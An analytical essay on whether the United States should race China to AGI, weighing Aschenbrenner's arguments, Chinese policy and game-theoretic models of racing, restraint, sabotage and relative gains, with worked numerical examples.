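In Aschenbrenner's worst case, a dictator uses superintelligence to stay in power forever. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse orders. Robots would obey, and AI systems could monitor every citizen for signs of dissent. The dictatorship could also impose its will on other countries.

He admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. But he cites its detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its threats against Taiwan as reasons not to take the risk. His argument therefore requires only a large enough chance of irreversible Chinese domination, not a prediction that China would seek it.

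The obvious objection is that China could make the same argument equally well. A Chinese official could point out that the United States has spent years restricting China's access to chips. The Action Plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the Special Competitive Studies Project wants the president to have options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals turn against the United States.

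Aschenbrenner answers that the two possible winners are different. He says he favours democracies because they allow competition and can correct their mistakes, and he hopes that the American constitution would restrain even a government with superintelligence. This gives Americans and their allies a good reason to prefer an American victory, but it gives Beijing no reason to accept one. If both governments follow his argument, both will race, and at most one can have the comfortable lead he recommends.

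Stating the argument in public may also make the rival more likely to race. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese leadership had not yet "woken up" to AGI. If he was right, American officials who announce that whoever wins in AI wins overall are helping to alert Chinese leaders to its importance.

### Whether restraint would hand China the lead

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. He told one newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high", according to the Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that shortly before his appointment, he rejected a pause on more advanced models, arguing that other countries would continue while the United States backed away.

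Aschenbrenner explains how China might use such a pause. He estimated in 2024 that its chips gave a third to a half as much performance for the money as Nvidia's, a gap that a determined government could afford. Over the previous decade, China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the key ideas it also needed, because a spy could explain those behind a new model in an hour-long call.

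He considers a treaty "fanciful" because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also understand how much they could gain by cheating. The arms reductions of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built more would still have faced destruction. With AGI, a secret programme that got a few months ahead might win everything.

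This objection to treaties is only as strong as the claim that a few months would be decisive. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a state would gain less by cheating, and an agreement would be easier to keep. But any agreement would be harder with as many rivals as Clayton lists. In Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he names Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and says "we need to stay ahead of them". A deal with Beijing would not satisfy someone who feared all four, although the other three have far less computing capacity than China.

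The United States might also be able to slow down without China's agreement. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that if American politicians slow their own companies, China should expect them to slow Chinese companies too, by cutting off chips and chipmaking tools. Otherwise the politicians would be accused of handing China the victory. Chinese officials insist publicly that they do not want American chips, but analysts there admit privately that Chinese companies would suffer badly without them.

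As long as China depends on those chips, the United States could slow down without losing its lead. That opportunity will shrink as China builds its own chip industry. Such a slowdown also relies on denying China chips, so Beijing would probably see it as another move in the race.

American policy leaves some room for coordination. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). But that same week he said he and Xi Jinping both wanted reasonable safety rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*. He gave no details, and a government can want rules that prevent accidents while refusing any that would slow it down.

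### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could determine whether humans keep control of superintelligence. A leader two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe, or move much of its computing capacity to safety research, while one only two months ahead would have to keep going. Trump has also suggested that winning would help with the risks.

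Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the technology's spread and rules for its safe use. His precedent is the nuclear order, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. China would have to trust the United States to keep its promise, even though the United States would be strong enough to break it.

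It is unclear whether anyone will have a long enough lead to pause without losing it. If the United States is four months ahead, a six-month pause puts it two months behind. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects other countries to stay close because AI companies are not ready to stop state hackers from stealing their models. Countries that stole models would be limited mainly by computing power.

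Aschenbrenner proposes lengthening the American lead by securing the laboratories and building the data centres in the United States. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, claims that the lead was already widening. It cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's answers) slowed Chinese progress within weeks. A few weeks is too short to show that the effect will last.

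A longer national lead would not by itself make companies more careful, because they also compete with each other. An American company two years ahead of China might be only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. The government would have to make them all slow down together, which the current administration does not want to do.

Safety research also uses up the lead a country needs for dominance. If an intelligence explosion makes a four-month lead enough for dominance, a leader that uses those months for safety research gives up that dominance. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a lead long enough for both, and he gives two years as an example. Nothing published about today's models suggests a lead that long.

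### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for moving quickly. In her paper for the Kreps and colleagues collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She draws on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened. If a government cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive, it assumes the worst and responds in kind. Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other.

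AGI could then reduce the uncertainty by helping governments simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and notice where their own plans might escalate a conflict. Kreps imagines countries and companies running separate simulations with shared methods, so that rivals would at least make similar forecasts. She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can observe each other's progress through test results and the size of data centres.

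Shortening the dangerous period helps only if racing does not make each year much more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a major crisis is 2 percent a year. The total chance is then 33 percent over 20 years, but only 10 percent over five. If racing shortens the period to five years but raises the yearly chance to 8 percent, the total is 34 percent, about the same as over the 20 slower years.

Brundage thinks haste would make the danger much worse. He expects companies and governments to cut corners on safety, and he fears that automated systems will escalate wars before people can intervene. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right about the date, the ambiguous period is already short and racing cannot shorten it much. In another of the papers, Karl Mueller points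 out that beliefs matter as much as real capabilities, since a government might attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

Kreps's historical example also counts against her argument. The United States had built its first nuclear weapons by 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, so the crises she mentions came after the technology arrived. Uncertainty continued because each side still had to learn what weapons the other had and what it would do with them. Uncertainty could also continue after AGI arrives, especially as people disagree about what counts as AGI.

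Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, so her argument is not really a case for winning. She criticises the idea that AGI is a secret weapon for whoever gets it first. Her approach relies on openness, and she accepts that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the laboratories, which would remove much of that openness.

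### Whether Beijing is in the same race

The case for winning assumes that China is trying to win too. Chinese policy documents put more weight on using AI, and none of the State Council's adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 requires China to build AGI first. A 2017 national plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but a country could achieve that through robots and factory software. Beijing also wants to make its own chips, which would protect it from American restrictions however it plans to use them.

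Chinese companies talk about AGI more openly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was Alibaba's main objective. American companies say the same, but a company's ambition does not prove that its government shares it.

Specialists interpret this evidence differently. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) considers China better organised than the United States to pursue AGI, citing two Beijing research institutes, BAAI and BIGAI, that openly aim for it. But institutes that study brains and train researchers fall far short of a national crash programme, and SCSP is using them to argue for more American spending. JPMorganChase's researchers see a strategy of adoption instead. China's low private investment in AI also suggests that it is not in an all-out race for AGI, though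 chip shortages and unrecorded state funding could partly explain the low figure.

Xi's speeches do not settle the matter. In July 2026 he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and urged countries to use open-source models, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He may mean it, but a country that is behind benefits from openness either way, because it can copy more.

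Some people in Beijing seem to share the fear of permanent loss. The Hindustan Times article describes a worry that even if China solves its chip shortage within a few years, it may be too late, and the country could become a "backwater". That fear would be a reason to race even for someone with no wish to dominate others.

The case for an American race changes with China's aim.

| If China is pursuing | What American restraint would risk | What would matter most |
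|---|---|---|
| A decisive lead through AGI | China might get there first | The best models, computing capacity and secure laboratories |
| Wide use of good-enough AI | Little in the short run, since China is not trying to reach AGI first | Adoption, exports and standards |
| Wide use now, with AGI as a later option | A smaller lead if China changes course | How soon the United States would notice the change |

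If China is mainly pursuing AI adoption, the military argument for racing loses most of its urgency. The economic argument still holds, because China could pull ahead through Sytsma's deployment flywheel. The United States would then gain more from speeding up adoption at home than from reaching AGI a few months sooner.

The last row of the table fits the evidence best, because China's government emphasises adoption while its leading companies aim for AGI. The United States would then need to know how quickly China could change course. A crash programme would require new data centres and power plants, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Stealing a finished model would give much less warning, though China would still need enough chips to run it on a large scale.

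## The case that the race defeats itself

People who argue for racing compare winning with losing. Their critics want governments to consider a third outcome, in which both sides hold back. They argue that this would leave both the United States and China better off. The critics disagree about why governments don't choose it. Some think a country gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and both end up worse off. Others think racing is against each country's own interest, and that governments race only because they expect their rivals to.

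Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a small game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* to show that either view can be right, depending on how the gains from racing compare with the danger.

### A trap for two sensible governments

In the game, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to race by taking resources away from reducing risks. One of them is certain to build it first. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, which is above zero because the loser can still use the technology once it spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the slower side wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both suffer a harm c, which covers dangers such as an AI nobody can control, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between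 great powers.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If both countries hold back, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. A country that races against a rival that holds back wins 70 percent of the time and can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10, or 66. If both race, the odds are even again and each can expect 50. A country that holds back while its rival races can expect 34.

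Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 66 instead of 60 or 50 instead of 34. So both race and get 50, although they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the margin between winning and losing. Here that is 0.2 × 80 = 16, more than the cost of 10. If the cost, c, were above 16, neither country would gain by starting a race, though each would still join one its rival had started. Mutual restraint and mutual racing would then both be stable, and the countries would have to coordinate on the better one.

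A prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because both players can gain from an agreement. In this example, the payoffs add up to 120 if both countries hold back and to 100 if either or both race. Once one country races, the contest becomes zero-sum, because the total stays at 100 whether or not the other joins in, and each can gain only what the other loses.

That result depends on c being the same whether one country races or both do, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If a race between both reduced each country's payoff by 30, a country facing a racing rival would get 34 by staying out and 30 by joining in. Each would then want to be the only one racing, as in the game of chicken.

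### The margin between winning and losing

Suppose the countries could agree beforehand to move 20 from the winner to the loser, so that A is 80 and B is 40. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 58, less than the 60 from holding back, so restraint is stable. The total prize is unchanged, but the winner's margin, which drives the race, is smaller. Adding 80 to both A and B in the first example would more than double the total prize, but a country would still gain 6 by racing against a restrained rival.

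The loser would have to believe that the winner would honour the transfer. If it expects the winner to withhold the technology instead, the incentive to race grows. In the last column of the table, the winner's restrictions are assumed to cut the loser's payoff from 40 to 20 without raising the winner's own payoff.

| A country's expected payoff | Winner 100, loser 20 | Winner 80, loser 40 | Winner 80, loser 20 |
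|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 66 | 58 | 52 |
| Both race | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 34 | 42 | 28 |

Export controls make the prize smaller, and a government that plans to use them to protect a future lead gives its rival a stronger reason to race now.

People who disagree about whether AI leads last are largely disagreeing about the size of this margin, A − B. If Sytsma is right that a lead can reinforce itself, A − B could be enormous, and restraint would be stable only if the danger were equally large. If leads erode, A − B is small and a modest danger is enough to make restraint stable. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's advice to come second suggests that B might even exceed A. Each country would then prefer the other to go first, and racing would be a mistake even if it were perfectly safe.

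Racing also has to improve a country's chances. If x were 0.4 in the first example, racing would gain only 8 and restraint would be stable. Abraham and colleagues mention, for example, that speed could help less than expected if hasty development causes minor accidents that turn the public against the technology.

### A prize that can be won only once

Rivals who face the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can often cooperate. A country that cheats can expect retaliation later, and if it cares enough about the future, that threat deters it. Trade agreements work partly this way. But a country that reaches AGI by cheating may no longer have to fear retaliation.

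Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds that ends when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim rewards from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both hold back, and a country racing alone gets F. If both have to choose one pace and keep to it until the end, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

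With the first set of numbers, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in a given round, holding back has to bring in at least 0.67 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to bring in at least 6 more. The required reward rises because countries that expect AGI sooner also expect fewer rounds in which to collect it.

Holding back may not benefit a country in the interim, because a country that develops AI faster will usually have better products to sell. Restraint is better during that period only if racing wastes money, causes accidents or draws talent away from more useful work.

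The threat of retaliation helps more. Suppose each country holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for good. If interim rewards are equal, a country that cheats is certain to lose 10, because the world ends up with a hastily built AGI, and it gains 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. On average, cheating therefore leaves it worse off as long as the chance of AGI arriving that soon is below 10/16, or 62.5 percent.

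A country can't retaliate against cheating it hasn't noticed. The table's last column shows how long a response to cheating could be delayed before restraint would break down.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Extra interim reward needed if choices are fixed | Longest safe delay before retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 9 rounds |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2 rounds |
| 50% | 6 | 1 round |
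| 70% | 14 | None |

If a round is a year and AGI is probably a decade away, slow and imperfect inspections would be enough. If AGI is probably two years away, each side would need to catch the other cheating within a year. Racing might also bring AGI sooner, which would shorten the safe delay further. The model leaves out this effect because p stays the same whatever the countries do.

Restraint is therefore most fragile just before AGI arrives, and governments that foresee this may break an agreement earlier. If two governments expect their agreement to collapse in 2030, neither can deter cheating in 2029 by threatening to race the following year, since it would race anyway. The same reasoning then applies to 2028. An agreement would be more likely to last if nobody could predict when AGI was close.

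### Whether racing is in a country's own interest

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be too dangerous to tempt any government that understood it, so governments are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if both assumptions were true.

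A rival that saw such a weapon coming would have reason to attack the data centres before the weapon was finished. A country could avoid that risk if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not need to race them. It could try to hide the project, but data centres and their power supply are hard to conceal. Its rivals might also hold off because they still expected to win, but they would then have to be close behind, leaving the leader no time for the safety work that Aschenbrenner wants a lead to allow. Preventing rivals from stealing the research would make it harder for them to keep up, but it would also give them more reason to use force.

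A system able to overpower the Chinese or American military would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. To give one country a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve faster than rivals could respond, and its builders would probably struggle to keep up too. Even a system that obeyed orders would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy that Aschenbrenner wants it to protect.

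Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This is why they believe inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

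The one-in-nine figure comes from the numbers Abraham and colleagues chose. In their game, the confidence a government needs is (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c, the gain from racing divided by the danger, c. With the first set of prizes, the required confidence changes with c as follows.

| Shared cost of a race (c) | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 | Restraint never pays |
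| 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 40% |
| 144 | 11% |

A government needs as little trust as in Katzke and Futerman's illustration only if it expects the race to do more damage than the whole prize is worth. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a substantial chance of killing everyone may well expect that much damage. Someone who thinks c is 20 also faces a trust dilemma, but needs to be 80 percent sure that the rival will hold back, and few governments have been that sure of an adversary.

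A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple test for when the danger is large enough. If winning is worth W, and a catastrophe is as bad as D, then nobody gains by starting a race once the chance of catastrophe exceeds

W / (W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. By their estimates, an agreement with China could be stable.

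The formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because a country loses only if its rival builds. But the worse losing would be, the surer a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a government should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, it has to be 71 percent sure. The prospect of a hostile winner, which Aschenbrenner warns about, therefore makes the peaceful outcome harder to reach without turning the race back into a prisoner's dilemma.

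Katzke and Futerman show how a government could still decide to build superintelligence. It might estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if it didn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of Chinese development below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even though the technology remained just as dangerous.

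### Why the argument is weaker for an economic race

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against its intended audience, people who want superintelligence for military dominance. The two accept that AGI is different, because a country could gain from spreading it through its economy without being the first to develop it. The fear of war is also weaker if the winner gains a larger share of world output over a decade.

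Inspections would also be harder. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because inspections can expose secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that this problem is smallest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and the technology is not yet part of everyday life. A project to build superintelligence might meet those conditions, as long as it needs unusually large data centres, but AGI that runs factories, hospitals and army logistics would not. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

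A race could still leave both sides worse off if neither gained a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts, like Winter-Levy, that greater strength is enough to control an opponent, and cites Vietnam and Afghanistan. If neither side can get far enough ahead, the race might end in a standoff like the Cold War, with better weapons and a higher risk of accidents. He also thinks an American crash programme could cause the Chinese one it was meant to beat.

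### When shared ruin fails to deter

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a darker conclusion from similar assumptions. Economists usually expect investors to delay an expensive project when its outcome is very uncertain. Tan, a finance scholar, argues that the United States and China are speeding up instead because staying out of the race would not protect either country if its rival's AI went wrong.

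Suppose AGI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

If V is 100, I is 20, π is 0.8, D is 500 and S is zero, the leader can expect to lose 40 and the follower 100. Deploying is therefore a bad investment, but it is better than letting the rival deploy. If D doubles to 1,000, the expected losses rise to 140 and 200, but leading is still better by 60 because the expected damage from a catastrophe is the same in both payoffs. Tan calls the range of V in which deploying loses on average but still beats following the "suicide region". With D at 500, it runs from 25, where leading and following are equally bad, to 150, where deploying would be worth it even without a rival.

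A nuclear standoff differs from the AGI race because a country that doesn't attack normally survives. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason each side has to wait. Tan thinks that AGI lacks this safeguard, and he predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly concludes that rational states will ignore a danger that everyone shares.

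But both of Tan's payoffs assume that somebody deploys. If neither country does, neither loses anything, which is better than losing 40. Including that option turns the example into a trust dilemma. If both race and each has an even chance of leading, each can expect to lose 70. A government should then hold back if it is at least 43 percent sure that its rival will. If D doubles, that threshold falls to 18 percent. So an accident that convinced both governments that AGI was more dangerous could make restraint easier.

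Tan's argument is stronger if both countries intend to deploy eventually. The value of AGI rises over time in his model, so each country might plan to wait until that value reaches 150. But each would have reason to deploy slightly earlier to avoid coming second, and the other would have reason to move earlier still. A promise to wait until AGI is worth the risk could therefore collapse long before that point, unless the two countries could monitor each other closely. Even good monitoring could backfire near the end of the wait, because a country that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

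### Sabotage and resilience

Countries can also compete by sabotaging each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games that begins with another prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. This resembles the invented example in which B disrupted A's growth and left both poorer than they could have been.

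Root then adds AGI-enabled weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' game, by contrast, repetition can help. This may be because sabotage can leave its victim too weak to retaliate in later rounds. Root finds a way out only after including dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others. These dangers could create the conditions for cooperation on limiting who has the technology.

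Games like this one leave out much of what governments can do. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries combine restraint with mutual assurances and greater resilience, instead of threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience. It recommends that the United States prepare for strategic disasters whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

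In Abraham and colleagues' game, resilience would lower c, which can make restraint unstable. With the first set of prizes and a c of 20, mutual restraint is stable and gives each country 60, while a race gives each 40. If better defences cut c to 10, a race gives each country 50, but restraint is no longer stable. Resilience is therefore a clear gain if the race will happen anyway, but it could be a loss if fear was preventing the race. Since the United States and China are already speeding up, the first case looks more likely.

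### Unequal rivals

Most of these games give both sides the same odds and the same payoffs, which real rivals rarely have. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both countries choose the same pace. Racing alone would raise this only to 95 percent, but if the follower raced alone, its own chance would rise from 10 to 40 percent. If the winner's prize (A) is 100, the loser's prize (B) is 20 and the cost of racing (c) is 10, racing alone adds 4 to the leader's expected prize, which is less than the cost, and 24 to the follower's. So the follower races, and the leader has to race too. The leader ends up with 82 and the follower with 18, compared with 92 and 28 if neither had raced.

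Sharing the prize is much harder here. To stop the follower from racing, the margin between winning and losing would have to fall below 33, for example with 75 for the winner and 45 for the loser. The leader could then expect only 72, compared with 82 from a race. A confident leader may therefore refuse a transfer that would have prevented a race between equals. The leader would not need to share the prize if it could detect a race early and respond at once. The follower would then expect 28 from holding back and 18 from racing, so it would hold back without a transfer.

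The United States and China may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that, with the first set of prizes, Washington believes c is 20 and Beijing believes it is 10. Beijing races whatever Washington does, so Washington races too, and the less worried government decides the outcome for both. Both also race if both are worried but each thinks the other is not. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise that the two sides need to share an assessment of the risk and know that they share it.

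Some governments might think that speed makes the world safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for shortening the period before AGI, which amounts to giving c a negative value. A government that accepted her argument would race even if winning brought no advantage. Abraham and colleagues consider a negative c implausible.

Fear can also speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. In Tan's example, leading was better than following by 60. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with only 70 percent, the advantage of leading rises to 110, or to 160 if the possible catastrophe is twice as bad. The more such a government worries about AGI, the more determined it is to build AGI first. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies, several of whom say they are racing because others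 would be less careful.

### Companies that race anyway

In Abraham and colleagues' model, governments decide how fast their companies work. In practice, companies also compete with each other, whatever Washington and Beijing have agreed. Each company would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster, so its value of c is much lower than its country's.

A single company that breaks an agreement can be enough to cause the shared harm, so the number of companies matters. If each has a 90 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 59 percent with five companies and 35 percent with ten. A rival government that needs to be 80 percent sure that all will comply would have good reason to race, even if it fully trusted the other government's intentions.

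Tan proposes making whoever deploys AGI pay if it goes wrong, through legal liability or money set aside in advance. In his example, a penalty of 300 would cancel the advantage of leading, since the leader would have a 20 percent chance of paying it. His formula for the penalty gives zero when the winner takes everything, but that contradicts his payoff equations. A court can impose such a penalty on a company, provided it collects the money before any catastrophe, but no court could make the United States or China pay.

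Domestic rules could therefore change what a government can offer its rival. If Washington could stop American companies from racing each other, Beijing would have to worry only about Washington's decision, and the same would be true in reverse. Other countries would matter less at first, because few control enough chips and data centres to build AGI themselves. But a long pause would give a third country or bloc time to catch up, and the United States and China would eventually have to include it in their agreement or expect it to race.

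## Whether states care about their share or their level of wealth

In the games where a race leaves both countries worse off, each country cares only about what it gets for itself. A government that also cares how much its rival gets may judge the same outcomes differently. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that every government cares about this to some extent, because no higher authority protects states from one another and each has to worry that a partner will use today's gains to gain power over it later. He concluded that a state will give up even "large absolute gains" if its partner would gain more.

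### Putting a price on a rival's gains

Grieco also wrote the argument as a formula for how much a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

Grieco uses k for how much a state cares about the gap between its own gains and its partner's. A state with a k of zero cares only about its own gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies, and higher between enemies.

If AGI raises the leader's economy from 100 to 150 and the follower's from 80 to 96, the leader gains 50 and the follower gains 16. Suppose each state values its own gain plus k times the difference between its gain and its rival's. The outcome is then worth 16 − 34k to the follower, who would prefer that neither country had AGI if k exceeds 0.47. It is worth 50 + 34k to the leader, which is positive however much the leader cares about the difference.

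Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco's formula is more lenient than his verbal argument. Under the verbal argument, a state should refuse a deal that would gain it 25 and its partner 60. Under the formula, with a k of 0.7, the state should accept, because its gain minus 0.7 times the gap of 35 is still positive, at 0.5.

The leader could also pay the follower to accept. With a k of 1, a payment of 6 is enough, because the follower then gains 22 and the leader 44. Even if the follower cared only about the gap, a payment of 17 would leave each with a gain of 33. But the follower would have to trust the leader to keep paying.

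Lieshout mainly objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state will join an ally that gets far more out of the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. A follower in AGI is in a similar position, because its refusal would rarely stop the leader. Suppose the leader went ahead alone and reached 140 while the follower stayed at 80. Refusing would then be worth −40k to the follower, which is worse than the deal's 16 − 34k for any k, so the follower should take the deal however much it minds the gap.

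A follower that cares about falling behind therefore has to slow the leader down. In the earlier example, sabotage left the two economies at 110 and 88, which is worth 8 − 2k to the follower. It prefers this to free growth if k is above 0.25. The leader could withhold its AI and end up with 140 against 80, but it would prefer that only if its own k were above 1.67. With these numbers, a follower mildly concerned about relative gains would sabotage the leader, while the leader would withhold its AI only if it cared more about the gap than about its own income. American controls on chip exports to China suggest that the US government either cares a great deal about the gap or expects to lose little income from the controls.

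Grieco's formula measures the gap between states in amounts, not proportions. If economies of 100 and 80 both grew by half, the leader would gain 50 and the follower 40. Under the formula, the follower would mind the wider gap even though its share had not changed. A government that only wanted to keep its share would object to fewer outcomes than the formula implies.

### When a gap in wealth becomes a threat

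Grieco's formula doesn't explain why k is high for some states and low for others. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) derives a state's concern about relative gains from the constraints it faces instead of assuming it as a preference. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a teacher of international relations, explains the idea by comparing states with companies. Economists assume that a company wants profit whether it is a monopolist or has competitors, but it behaves differently in the two cases. Similarly, a state that only wants to be rich may worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them against it.

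Suppose the follower cares only about its own income. A deal would raise its income by 16 and the leader's by 50, and the leader could later use its extra resources to take 60 from the follower by force. If using force would cost the leader 80, it won't attack, and the follower can ignore the gap in gains. If new weapons reduce that cost to 40, the leader gains by attacking, and the deal leaves the follower 44 worse off, because it gains 16 and then loses 60.

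A follower that doesn't know what the leader will do should accept the deal if it puts the chance of an attack below 16/60, or about 27 percent. At exactly that chance, it would be indifferent to the deal, just as it would be with a k of 0.47 in Grieco's formula, so a high k can come from fear of attack alone.

A permanent lead gives the leader more time to use its advantage. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the leader's government decides to use force, the chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is 64 percent. The follower in this example can accept a lead that lasts up to about fifteen years. If the lead is permanent, the follower has to trust every future government of the leader.

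However, if nuclear deterrence holds, as Winter-Levy and Fearon expect, trying to conquer a nuclear power will remain too dangerous even for a much richer country whose lead is permanent. A follower with nuclear weapons could then let the leader pull ahead without fearing for its own survival.

A state with a smaller economy could still lose a lot without a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also affect how they settle disputes in peacetime. If a leader with twelve times the follower's output spent 5 percent of that output on its armed forces, the follower would need to spend 60 percent of its own to match that spending. The leader could then expect better terms on disputed islands, shipping routes or trade rules, even if neither side attacked.

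Fearon also finds that arming can lead to more arming. When a state spends money on deterrence, it gains less from peace, so war becomes relatively more attractive and its rival needs stronger forces to deter it. A permanent economic lead therefore meets Powell's condition even between nuclear powers, though the follower stands to lose influence more than survival.

### Two rivals or many

Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains matter less when there are more countries. A simple extension of Grieco's formula shows why. Suppose the follower compares its own gain of 16 with the average gain of all other countries, and countries outside the deal gain nothing. Each additional country outside the deal then lowers that average, so the leader's gain matters less to the follower.

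| Number of countries | Average gain of the others | Follower refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 24 |
| 5 | 12.5 | It always accepts |

The follower still falls behind the leader, but it pulls ahead of everyone else. If there are enough other countries, refusing the deal would worsen the follower's overall position.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that such results depend on two hidden and inaccurate assumptions. The example above depends on one of them, that the follower worries equally about every country. If the follower instead gives the leader 90 percent of the weight, because only the leader could dominate it, it refuses once k is above 0.55, and the other countries make almost no difference.

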